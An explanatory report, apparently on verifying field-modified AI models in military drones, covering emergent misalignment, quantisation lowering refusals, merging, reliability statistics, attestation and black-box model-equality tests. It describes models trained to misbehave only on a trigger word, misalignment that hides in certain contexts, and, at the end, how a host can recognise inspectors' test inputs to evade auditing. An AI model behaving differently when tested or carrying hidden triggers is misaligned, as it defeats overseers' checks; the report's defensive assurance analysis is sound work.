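The effect can also depend on details of the data that seem unimportant. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers later traced much of the apparent improvement to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of emergent misalignment contested. One clue is that fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated ones (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). One would expect this if both kinds of prompt use the same weights.

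Countermeasures often suppress misaligned behaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews earlier work in which three methods in practical use reduced the rate of misaligned answers but left some that appeared only in certain contexts, including harmless ones. A model repaired this way could pass a standard test and still misbehave in service.

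### Adapters are small and removable

An adapter is the easiest to reverse of the changes that involve weights. The most common type adds two small tables of numbers to a layer. If the layer has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million weights, an adapter of *rank* 8 has 8 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The computer multiplies the two tables and adds the result to the layer's weights, so the 16,000 numbers can adjust all of them.

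The effect of an adapter therefore can't be judged well from its size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which for this layer would have 2,000 numbers. Schreiber and Goldstein also used adapters in their experiments on open models. These results are a good reason to test an adapter more widely than with the targeted regression tests that Afdideh and colleagues suggest may be enough for a change to part of a model.

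Separate adapters for separate conditions work like the extra weight *v* in the toy example. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) trained a different adapter for each place where a video system had to work, and set how much of each to use automatically. This beat methods that replayed old data. With plain retraining, the system's average accuracy at recognising actions could end up lower than with no retraining at all. In a basement, the system with adapters sometimes wrongly used those for the upstairs rooms and the garage as well. A drone could make a similar mistake at the edge of a snowfield.

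Removing an adapter exactly restores the original behaviour only if the original weights are intact. Some users merge the adapter into the weights to get a single file. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes doing this repeatedly with a compressed model. Each round expanded the weights, added the adapter and compressed the result, which introduced an error of about 0.1–0.3%. Subtracting the adapter later would not remove that error, so restoring the unit's original behaviour exactly would require the original file.

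### Quantisation can change refusals while quality holds

Quantisation can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when its text quality barely changes, though people often treat the compressed copy as the same model. It involves no further training, but a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six language models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of the combinations, text quality stayed within about two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all ten.

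The format made a large difference. Only 11 combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods, but they accounted for seven of the ten. Milder compression changed refusals by less than three points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compressing a model can make it refuse requests more often or less often. On 400 prompts written to get around safety training, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance did not reflect better judgement. In a different test, which measured how easily refusals break down, the share of harmful replies from a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

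Kadadekar had found that compressed copies of the same Llama model refused less often, by 21 to 23 points. The two studies used different compression methods and different prompts, so both results can be right. In both studies, the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals.

To find out why copies differ, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, which kept their overall size but destroyed their pattern. On average the shuffled errors had almost no effect, while the real ones shifted behaviour roughly in proportion to their size. The shift therefore depends on which weights the rounding moves and in which direction, so nobody can predict it from the number of bits alone.

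Kaya also found that an 8-bit copy, though very close to the original, gave a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate hardly changed. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that compression has done harm. A tester needs to give both versions the same large set of prompts and compare the rates.

Both studies measured refusals in small language models, so their figures don't apply to a target-recognition model. A programme office could still use the same method by running the original and compressed detectors on the same pictures and counting the differences in their outputs.

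### Merging can lose one model's skill

*Merging* combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models without further training. Two brigades might want to do this if each had improved a shared model, one for snow and the other for camouflage nets.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, Gemma-3-1B. One learned to sort medical requests into four levels of harm and got 77.0% right. The other learned to refuse harmful requests and refused 88.0% of them. They then merged the two models with four standard methods, giving both models equal weight. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of harmful requests, but the best of them sorted only 12.9% of medical requests correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing.

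The two sets of changes did not point in opposite directions, but those from the refusal training dominated the result. They were four to five times larger in each layer, partly because that training used about 29 times as many examples. When the researchers repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data, three of the methods still sorted no more than 10.5% correctly. The fourth reached 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%. The experiment covered only one pair of skills in one small model, and other weightings might do better.

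Merging affects some behaviours more than others. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports tests in which researchers blended two fine-tuned models back towards their original versions. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its source models had. The two brigades would need to test the merged model on snow, nets and the original daylight pictures, even if each brigade's own model had passed.

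### Prompts and thresholds leave the weights alone

Changing a prompt does not alter the model's weights, and the operator can undo the change by restoring the old text. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish a question typed once from a standing prompt that the system uses every day and treat an update to a standing prompt as a change to the system.

A different prompt can reveal behaviour that earlier tests missed. When Betley and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models to answer as program code, the models gave misaligned answers more often, even those that had seemed normal when asked ordinary questions. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request. Good results with one prompt are therefore limited evidence of how a model will respond to another, especially if somebody has fine-tuned it in between.

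The effect of a new threshold is much easier to predict, because the model gives every object the same score as before. If the programme office kept the scores from its trials, it can work out the effect without flying again. Suppose the trials included 1,000 sheds, of which 10 scored at least 0.80 and another 60 scored between 0.60 and 0.80. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 would raise the number of false detections from 10 to 70. The office could use the same method to count the extra vehicles the model would find.

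The calculation holds only while the weights stay the same and conditions are like those in the trials. In the toy example, training for snow eventually raised the shed's score from 0.60 to 1.20. A crew that fine-tunes its model may therefore change what a threshold of 0.80 does without changing the number in the settings file.

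## How much test evidence survives a change?

An old test result can still count after a change, but often for much less than people expect. If an assessor is 99% sure that a change did no harm, the remaining 1% doubt can outweigh thousands of successful trials of the old version. Even a brief test of the new version reduces that doubt faster than more testing of the old one.

### Counting trials without a failure

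Suppose a drone's target-recognition model fails on a proportion *p* of the scenes it meets, by missing a vehicle or reporting one that isn't there. It gets one scene right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* scenes in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a model failing at rate *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

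(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives the number of trials:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001 this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A tester who allows for one failure needs about 4,740 trials to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports that this rate was the requirement for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Testing soon becomes impractical for much stricter targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but accepts that it can hardly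 demonstrate extremely high reliability.

The 95% is how often the test would catch a bad model, not the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.1%. To estimate that kind of probability, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a probability before the test and updates it with the results.

### What the count takes for granted

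The formula works only if the trials are independent, come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and all test one configuration. Salako and Muhammad make similar assumptions about a safety monitor in a self-driving car in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). They accept that independence is approximate at best, because one decision often resembles the next. A drone camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 3,000 in two minutes, but if they all show the same truck on the same road, they provide little more evidence than one trial.

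Field modification breaks the assumption that every trial tested the same configuration. If a crew fine-tunes the model after 2,000 successful trials and then runs another 995, the new version has passed only 995. Those trials alone rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, whereas 2,995 successful trials of a single version would rule out rates above about 0.1%.

Starting the tests again may be impractical. At ten minutes per test flight, 2,995 flights take about 500 hours, and the Pentagon's plan for nightly retraining would restart the count each time. Running stored pictures through a model is much quicker but doesn't test the rest of the drone.

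Some evidence survives a change. If a crew lowers the detection threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing the weights, the model will detect every vehicle it detected before. Old evidence about missed vehicles therefore remains valid as a worst case, but not old evidence about false detections. An assessor can use this argument only if the log separates the two kinds of failure and records the software version with each result. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without the type of failure can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

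### The cost of doubt about a change

When a crew changes the weights, there is usually no such simple argument, and somebody has to judge how likely it is that the change did no harm. Call this probability *c*. Let *p*_old be the old version's failure rate and *p*_worst the highest rate the new version could have if the change did do harm. The expected failure rate of the new version is then at most:

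*c* × *p*_old + (1 − *c*) × *p*_worst

With *c* = 0.99, *p*_old = 0.001 and *p*_worst = 1, this gives:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

The bound is 1.1%, eleven times the old rate, almost entirely because of doubt about the change. It would still be 1% even if the old version never failed. To keep it below 0.2%, the assessor would have to be 99.9% sure that the change was harmless. That would be hard to justify for fine-tuning, because a thermal detector lost 90% of its original ability while its weights seemed almost unchanged.

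This figure averages over the assessor's uncertainty. The new version probably still fails 0.1% of the time, but the calculation includes a 1% chance that it fails every time. A crew would surely notice a system that always failed. If the crew could be certain of noticing any failure rate above 10%, *p*_worst would be 0.1 and the bound would fall to about 0.2%.

### A few trials of the new version

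Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how to combine an old record with new trials when engineers replace software, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, with a version they think is better. The assessor states their confidence that the old version's failure rate is at most *p*_old, and their confidence *c* that the new version is no worse. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, finds the one that gives the highest expected failure rate after the new version has passed *n* trials.

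The table applies their formula to an assessor who is 99% sure that the old version fails no more than 0.1% of the time:

| Successful trials of the new version | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Ten trials help so much because a version that always fails can't pass even one. With *c* = 0.9, the most damaging possibility left after ten successes is a version that fails about 10% of the time, which has a 37% chance of passing all ten. But much of the result still depends on the assessor's prior confidence. Under the ordinary trial-count formula, which doesn't use that confidence, ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%.

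The value of *c* therefore needs a good justification. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of anyone quantifying this kind of belief. For a bug fix, they suggested 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve software than to make it worse. That reasoning is less convincing for fine-tuning, which can improve a model's performance in snow while worsening it in daylight.

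More trials never lower the bound below *p*_old, because the assessor has claimed only that the new version is no worse than the old one. To go lower, the assessor needs evidence that the old version may be much better than 0.1%, or even free of faults. Engineers can sometimes argue this for a simple protection system, but not for a detector known to miss some vehicles.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn assessors against using their beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even when they are certain that the new version is no worse. This is optimistic once trials begin, although it looks cautious. The change may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass the trials undetected.

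A related problem arises when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) observes that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or throw it away. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and difficult scenes fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenes without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

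The calculation applies only when a system moves to easier conditions, so it would not help a drone that moves from summer into snow. People can also be wrong about which conditions are easier. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new flights would be no more demanding for it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

### Running both versions on the same pictures

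A *paired regression test* replaces much of the guesswork about *c* with a measurement. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same pictures and counts how often their answers differ. The new version can fail on a picture only if the old one also failed or the two gave different answers, so:

*p*_new ≤ *p*_old + *d*

Here *d* is the proportion of pictures on which the versions differ. If they agree on 2,995 independent pictures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that *d* is below 0.1%. If the old version's failure rate is also below 0.1%, the new version's is below 0.2%. Each claim has a 5% chance of error, so confidence in the combined result is at least 90%.

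Nobody has to label the pictures to count differences, so a unit could use video from recent flights, as long as the conditions match those in which testers measured *p*_old. But the bound is not much use when the unit wants the model to behave differently, for instance by finding more vehicles in snow. The tester then needs labelled pictures to see whether each difference is an improvement. Suppose a test of 1,000 labelled pictures gives these results:

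| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 938 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 48 |

The old version fails on 50 pictures and the new one on 60. If these totals came from two separate sets of 1,000 pictures, the difference could easily be due to chance, because it is about as large as the random error in such a comparison, one percentage point. A paired test ignores the 986 pictures on which both versions pass or both fail. On the other 14, the new version does worse on 12 and better on two. If the change had made no overall difference, the probability of a result at least this bad would be 0.6%, the same as that of getting 12 or more heads in 14 coin tosses.

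Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, used paired runs to carry over a stronger guarantee. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration of the picture smaller than a certain radius can change it:

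radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*_A)

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise, and *p*_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. The researchers run some of the same noisy copies through the changed network, find an upper limit ζ on how often its answers differ from the original's, and replace *p*_A with *p*_A − ζ. If σ = 1, *p*_A = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the guaranteed radius shrinks only from 1.28 to 1.23.

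The method saves time because a small disagreement rate (ζ) takes fewer samples to measure than a proportion near one half. For 8-bit quantisation, ζ averaged less than 0.01 on two image classifiers. Recertifying one of them on 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. Recertifying the other, which classifies larger photographs, was only 1.24 to 1.33 times faster. With 20% of that network's weights removed, the method was sometimes slower than recertifying from scratch.

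### Reusing a mathematical proof

*Formal verification* proves that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined set. For example, it might prove that a network gives the same answer however a picture is altered, as long as no pixel changes by more than 2%.

In the networks these tools usually handle, a neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The verifier calculates a rough lower limit on the network's output. If the limit is too low to prove the property, the verifier picks a neuron and handles its two cases separately, which makes the limits more accurate. It continues until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property. A network with *n* neurons can have up to 2^*n* cases, so it matters a great deal which neurons the verifier splits.

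*Incremental verification* reuses the old proof's choices about how to split the problem into cases after a network changes. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN, which saves the tree of cases from the old network, removes splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the shortened tree. In the paper's example with four neurons, a proof from scratch takes nine calculations of the lower limit, compared with five when starting from the old tree and three from the shortened one.

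IVAN uses the old proof only to find the new one faster. It recalculates the limits with the new weights, so the new proof is as strong as one made from scratch, and the assessor doesn't have to estimate *c* for the proved property.

The average speed-up was 2.4 times for networks that classify small images and 3.8 times for networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The largest speed-up was 43 times, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. These networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, far fewer than a typical modern object detector has.

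The main tests of IVAN used quantised copies, whose weights stay close to the originals. When the researchers changed every weight at random by 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of five networks. Fine-tuning can change weights more than that. The thermal detector's similarity score of 0.987 implies that its weights changed by at least 16% overall. The comparison is rough because fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, but it suggests that an old proof may be little help after substantial retraining. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same pattern with another proof method, where many old results no longer carry over after a large modification.

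*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool, Olive, which performs about as well as IVAN when the property holds and clearly better when it doesn't. This is useful after a field modification, when an assessor mainly wants to find out quickly whether something has broken. *Revisiting Differential Verification* tries to prove directly that a reduced and retrained network behaves equivalently to the original, which is a formal counterpart to the paired test.

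The proof can also come before the change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight such that the model keeps a stated accuracy on the old task as long as every weight stays within its range. A unit can then train the model however it likes, provided it moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

Guaranteeing that a model keeps an old ability can prevent it from learning a new one, as the one-weight detector described earlier shows. The detector handles daylight vehicles and sheds correctly while *w* is at least 1.6 and below 2.67. Training for snow pulls *w* towards 4, but the method would stop it just short of 2.67. The white vehicle would then score about 0.67, and the detector would still miss it.

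Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues changed only a final layer in their tests on large pretrained models, and their limits become less precise as networks get deeper. The guarantee also depends on the number of old pictures. With 1,000 pictures, correcting for sampling error lowers the accuracy they can guarantee at 95% confidence by almost four percentage points.

A proof about the weights alone is weaker evidence because it does not limit how the model behaves. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic way to prove, without revealing the weights, that an update stayed within declared limits, such as a maximum size or rank. For GPT-2, an old language model, the proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Since a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, proof that an update had a low rank would not show that it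 was safe.

### Sampling a fleet of 1,000 drones

Paired tests and incremental proofs compare two known versions. A fleet may contain many versions, and its average failure rate can hide a dangerous minority. Suppose 50 of the army's 1,000 drones carry a change that makes them fail 10% of the time, while the other 950 fail 0.1% of the time:

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595

The fleet's average failure rate is about 0.6%. If the army required a rate below 1%, the fleet would meet the requirement on average, but a crew with a modified drone would face ten times the permitted rate. If every drone flew equally often, the 50 modified drones would cause 84% of all failures.

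Testing every drone a few times might not reveal the group. With three trials each, testers would expect about 15 failures among the modified drones and three among the rest. If the log didn't include each drone's configuration, they would see only 18 failures in 3,000 trials. They couldn't identify the modified drones from the failures alone, because each one has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing all three trials.

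Inspecting configurations takes much less work. If a proportion *q* of a large fleet is modified, the chance that *m* randomly chosen drones are all unmodified is (1 − *q*)^*m*. The trial-count formula therefore also gives the number of drones to inspect, with *q* in place of *p*:

| Share of fleet modified | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Exact figure for 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
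| 5% | 59 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 |
| 0.1% (one drone) | 2,995 | 950 |

The exact figures are lower because an inspector doesn't check the same drone twice. Finding no modified drones among 59 is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the fleet are modified, but the fleet could still contain dozens of them. If only one drone were modified, the army would have to inspect nearly all of the fleet to be 95% sure of finding it.

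The inspector must also choose drones at random across the whole fleet. Suppose the 1,000 drones belong to 20 brigades of 50, and one brigade has modified all of its drones. An inspector who checks every drone in two randomly chosen brigades examines 100 drones but has only a 10% chance of visiting that brigade. Checking three drones in each brigade takes 60 inspections and is certain to find the change, if the inspector can recognise a modified drone.

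## How can an inspector tell which version is running?

An inspector who can read a drone's files can identify its software in seconds, because a short calculation shows whether a file is identical to the approved one. The check covers only the files the inspector includes, and it doesn't show whether the version is safe. An inspector who can't read the files has to give the model inputs and infer the version from its outputs, which takes longer and is sometimes wrong.

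### Hashes and signatures

Hashes can reveal edits to a drone's files just as they do for aircraft software. SHA-256, a common *cryptographic hash*, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash. If the hash of the weights file on drone 417 matches the one the programme office published, the drone's file is identical to the office's.

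A hash mismatch is less informative than a match, because the hash changes just as completely when someone saves the same weights in a new format as when a crew retrains the whole model. A quantised copy also has its own hash, so the office has to list the hash of every copy it approves.

A *digital signature* shows who approved a file. The office signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This suits isolated units, because an inspector can check a new version without a new list of hashes. But the signature stays valid after the office withdraws a faulty version, so a crew could load that version and it would still pass the check. To prevent this, the drone or the inspector also needs a list of withdrawn versions or a minimum version number.

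Many field modifications leave the weights file as it was:

| Change | Hash of the weights file | How an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Changes | Compare the hash with the approved one |
| Quantisation | Changes | Compare the hash with the list of approved copies |
| Separate adapter | Stays the same | Hash the adapter file and check whether the software loads it |
| Lower threshold | Stays the same | Hash or read the settings file |
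| New prompt | Stays the same | Hash or read the prompt file |
| Different camera or lens | Stays the same | Look at the hardware and photograph a test scene |

Hashing everything on the drone would catch all of these except the camera. But that hash would also change with every flight log and new map, so the office first has to separate the files that should stay fixed from those that may change.

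### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including those that other components depend on. An AI bill of materials adds the parts that shape a model's behaviour. For a drone with a snow adapter, it might list the base model, the adapter, the storage format, the threshold, the prompt and the image sets used in each round of training.

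If the office later learns that one collection of pictures had wrong labels, it can use the list to find every drone whose model was trained on them, which it couldn't do from hashes alone. However, the list's accuracy depends on whoever compiled it. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that the adapter is the listed file, but not that the crew trained it on the listed pictures.

The Department of War requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) for any software it develops, buys or operates, including firmware. The requirement comes from Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026. Each part of the department must keep its SBOMs accurate and use a build process that generates verifiable evidence of where the software came from. Its security and resilience requirements must also address rollback. Software from research and prototype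 budgets is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use, so a firmware patch on a drone in service needs an SBOM unless the department grants an exception.

The instruction's record-keeping rule for AI is narrower. Software teams must record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". This covers a coding model that wrote part of a drone's firmware or its tests. As worded, it does not cover the target-recognition model on the drone or the pictures a unit used to fine-tune it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) also presents the rule as one about developing software with AI.

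A broader reading is possible, because DoW says one purpose of the record is to trace "AI-driven components", and a deployed model might fall under the general SBOM rule. But the instruction's definition of software mainly covers programs made of instructions, rules, routines or statements, and does not mention weights. Another paragraph clearly applies to deployed AI and requires performance benchmarks, a check before deployment and monitoring in operation. A unit could therefore have to show that its model performs well without having to record which weights and training data it used.

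### Attestation when a drone returns to base

The files in a drone's storage may differ from those it is running. With *secure boot*, each program in the start-up sequence checks the signature of the next one and refuses to run it if the check fails. With *measured boot*, the device records the hash of each program as it loads. *Attestation* is the device's signed report of what it has loaded.

*Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype for delivery drones. One area of the processor, isolated from the ordinary software, holds the drone's private key and the hashes from start-up. The hashes form a chain:

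new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. For the army's drone 417, an exchange might go like this:

1. When the army receives the drone, the protected area of its processor creates a private key that never leaves it. The programme office records the matching public key under number 417.
2. Each time the drone starts, it hashes the firmware, operating system, weights, adapter and settings file before loading them, and adds each hash to the chain.
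3. After the drone lands, an inspector connects a laptop, which sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The protected area signs the random number, the final value of the chain and the list of loaded files.
5. The laptop checks the signature with the public key for drone 417 and confirms that the random number is the one it sent. A crew therefore can't replay a good report from last month.
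6. The laptop recalculates the chain from the list and compares each hash with the approved one. Everything matches except the settings file.
7. The inspector reads the file, finds a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.80, and checks whether the drone has a waiver before restoring the approved value.

The laptop could save the result under the drone's number, which would give the office the software record that Ukraine's property accounts lack.

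The report describes what the drone has loaded since it last started, so if the crew changes the battery after landing, the inspector learns what the drone loaded on the ground and not what it flew with. The inspector would have to connect before anyone cut the power, or the drone would have to save a signed report during each flight.

The drone must also measure the right files. If step 2 leaves out the settings file, the report won't show the changed threshold. Hashes taken at start-up can miss changes an attacker makes later in memory, and *Privaros* relies on a separate protection against some of those. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists other attacks that a secure scheme must withstand, including bypassing secure boot and taking over the computers that check the reports.

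### Identifying a model by its answers

Sometimes an inspector can't read the model, for example because it runs on a contractor's server or in a sealed unit, and has to compare its outputs with those of an approved copy instead. A detector normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same picture, so the inspector can run a paired test. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two identical models can give different answers, and the inspector has to compare many answers from each.

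Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by measuring how alike the answers are:

distance = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose an approved model describes a blurred object as a truck 80% of the time and a tractor 20% of the time, while a changed copy says truck 60% of the time and tractor 40%. Two answers from the approved model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the changed copy match with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance between the models is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if they were identical. To check whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the tester pools the answers, randomly splits them into two new sets many times, and counts how often the new sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

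Later methods need fewer answers from the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text that the model returns. They look for prompts where two words are almost tied as the most likely next word, because a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

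*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the inspector has a trusted copy of the model and knows the random numbers the supplier used. The copy should then choose almost exactly the same words as the supplier's model.

In the table, AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. A token is a word or part of a word.

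| Method | Answers needed for one test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers | 250 (25 prompts, about 10 answers each) | Detected 77.4% of changed models (median), with a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Probabilities of the next word | 10, of one token each | AUC 0.915 |
| Near-tied prompts | 15 (5 prompts, 3 answers each), of one token each | AUC 0.90, or 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning |
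| Trusted copy with the same random numbers | 300 tokens in total | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation |

These counts exclude the answers needed from the original model for comparison. The near-tie method also requires a search for suitable prompts, and this search succeeded on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services.

A 5% false-alarm rate would cause trouble in a large fleet. If 50 of 1,000 drones carried a changed language model and the similarity test performed as in the table, it would flag about 39 of the changed drones and 48 of the unchanged ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false. The test could help inspectors choose which drones to examine more closely, but an alarm would be weak evidence against any particular crew.

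### Where answer tests fail

The similarity test did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where it detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. Programs that try to recognise a model by its writing style were right about 50% of the time on compressed copies, the same as guessing. Asking a model about its own size or compression gave a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

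Adapters are also hard to detect, which matters because they are a convenient way to modify a model in the field. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found this with all three methods they compared. The likely reason is that training an adapter changes the model much less than full fine-tuning does. In one small model, a single step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. Longer training narrowed the gap, but the change was still about 250 times smaller after 256 steps.

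Tests can also flag a model that nobody has changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word in the model's output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times on settings that should remove randomness, produced 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and never got an exact match. If a fleet has two types of processor, the inspector should measure how much the same model's outputs normally differ between them before looking for modifications.

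Even so, these tests have found many differences in commercial services. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The near-tie method found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the supplier had redirected users to an entirely different model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months. They could not tell what had changed, and the two suppliers that replied would not share details.

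*Fingerprinting* is a related method for identifying the model. *LLMmap* (2024) sends a set of crafted questions and matches the replies to a list of known versions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it on 24 services from unofficial resellers. Eleven failed the identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence, not proof, and warn that a service that passes once may later change.

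Fingerprinting is less useful for detecting field modifications. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that developers design fingerprints to survive fine-tuning so that they can recognise stolen copies. An inspector checking for fine-tuning needs a test whose result changes when the model has been fine-tuned.

If a supplier cooperates, attestation on its servers is better evidence than any of these tests. Cai and colleagues found that attestation on one server with 64 simultaneous requests reduced total output by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word by 16%. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would be stronger still, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) per token.

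### A host that recognises the test

A dishonest contractor could keep a copy of the approved model and use it only to answer inspectors. *VerIDeep* (2018) seemed to make this difficult for image classifiers. It uses ordinary pictures, altered slightly so that even small changes to the weights would affect the model's answer. Fewer than ten of these pictures were enough to detect more than 99% of attacks, and a host was not expected to be able to tell them from normal ones.

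*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host can often tell test pictures from ordinary ones. Suppose modifying the model changes its answer on 45% of test pictures but only 5% of ordinary ones. A host could run every incoming picture through the original and a modified copy, and treat it as a test if the answers differ. This would catch 45% of the tests and correctly pass 95% of the ordinary pictures, an average of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method works better when the test pictures are more sensitive to modification.

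Hoque and colleagues also trained detectors that look for other signs. When the host knew which of five methods the inspector used to make test pictures, the detectors reached an average AUC of at least 0.989. They did worse against some unfamiliar methods, and recognised only 54% of the test pictures from one of them. Pictures that were harder to recognise tended to be less sensitive or harder to generate.

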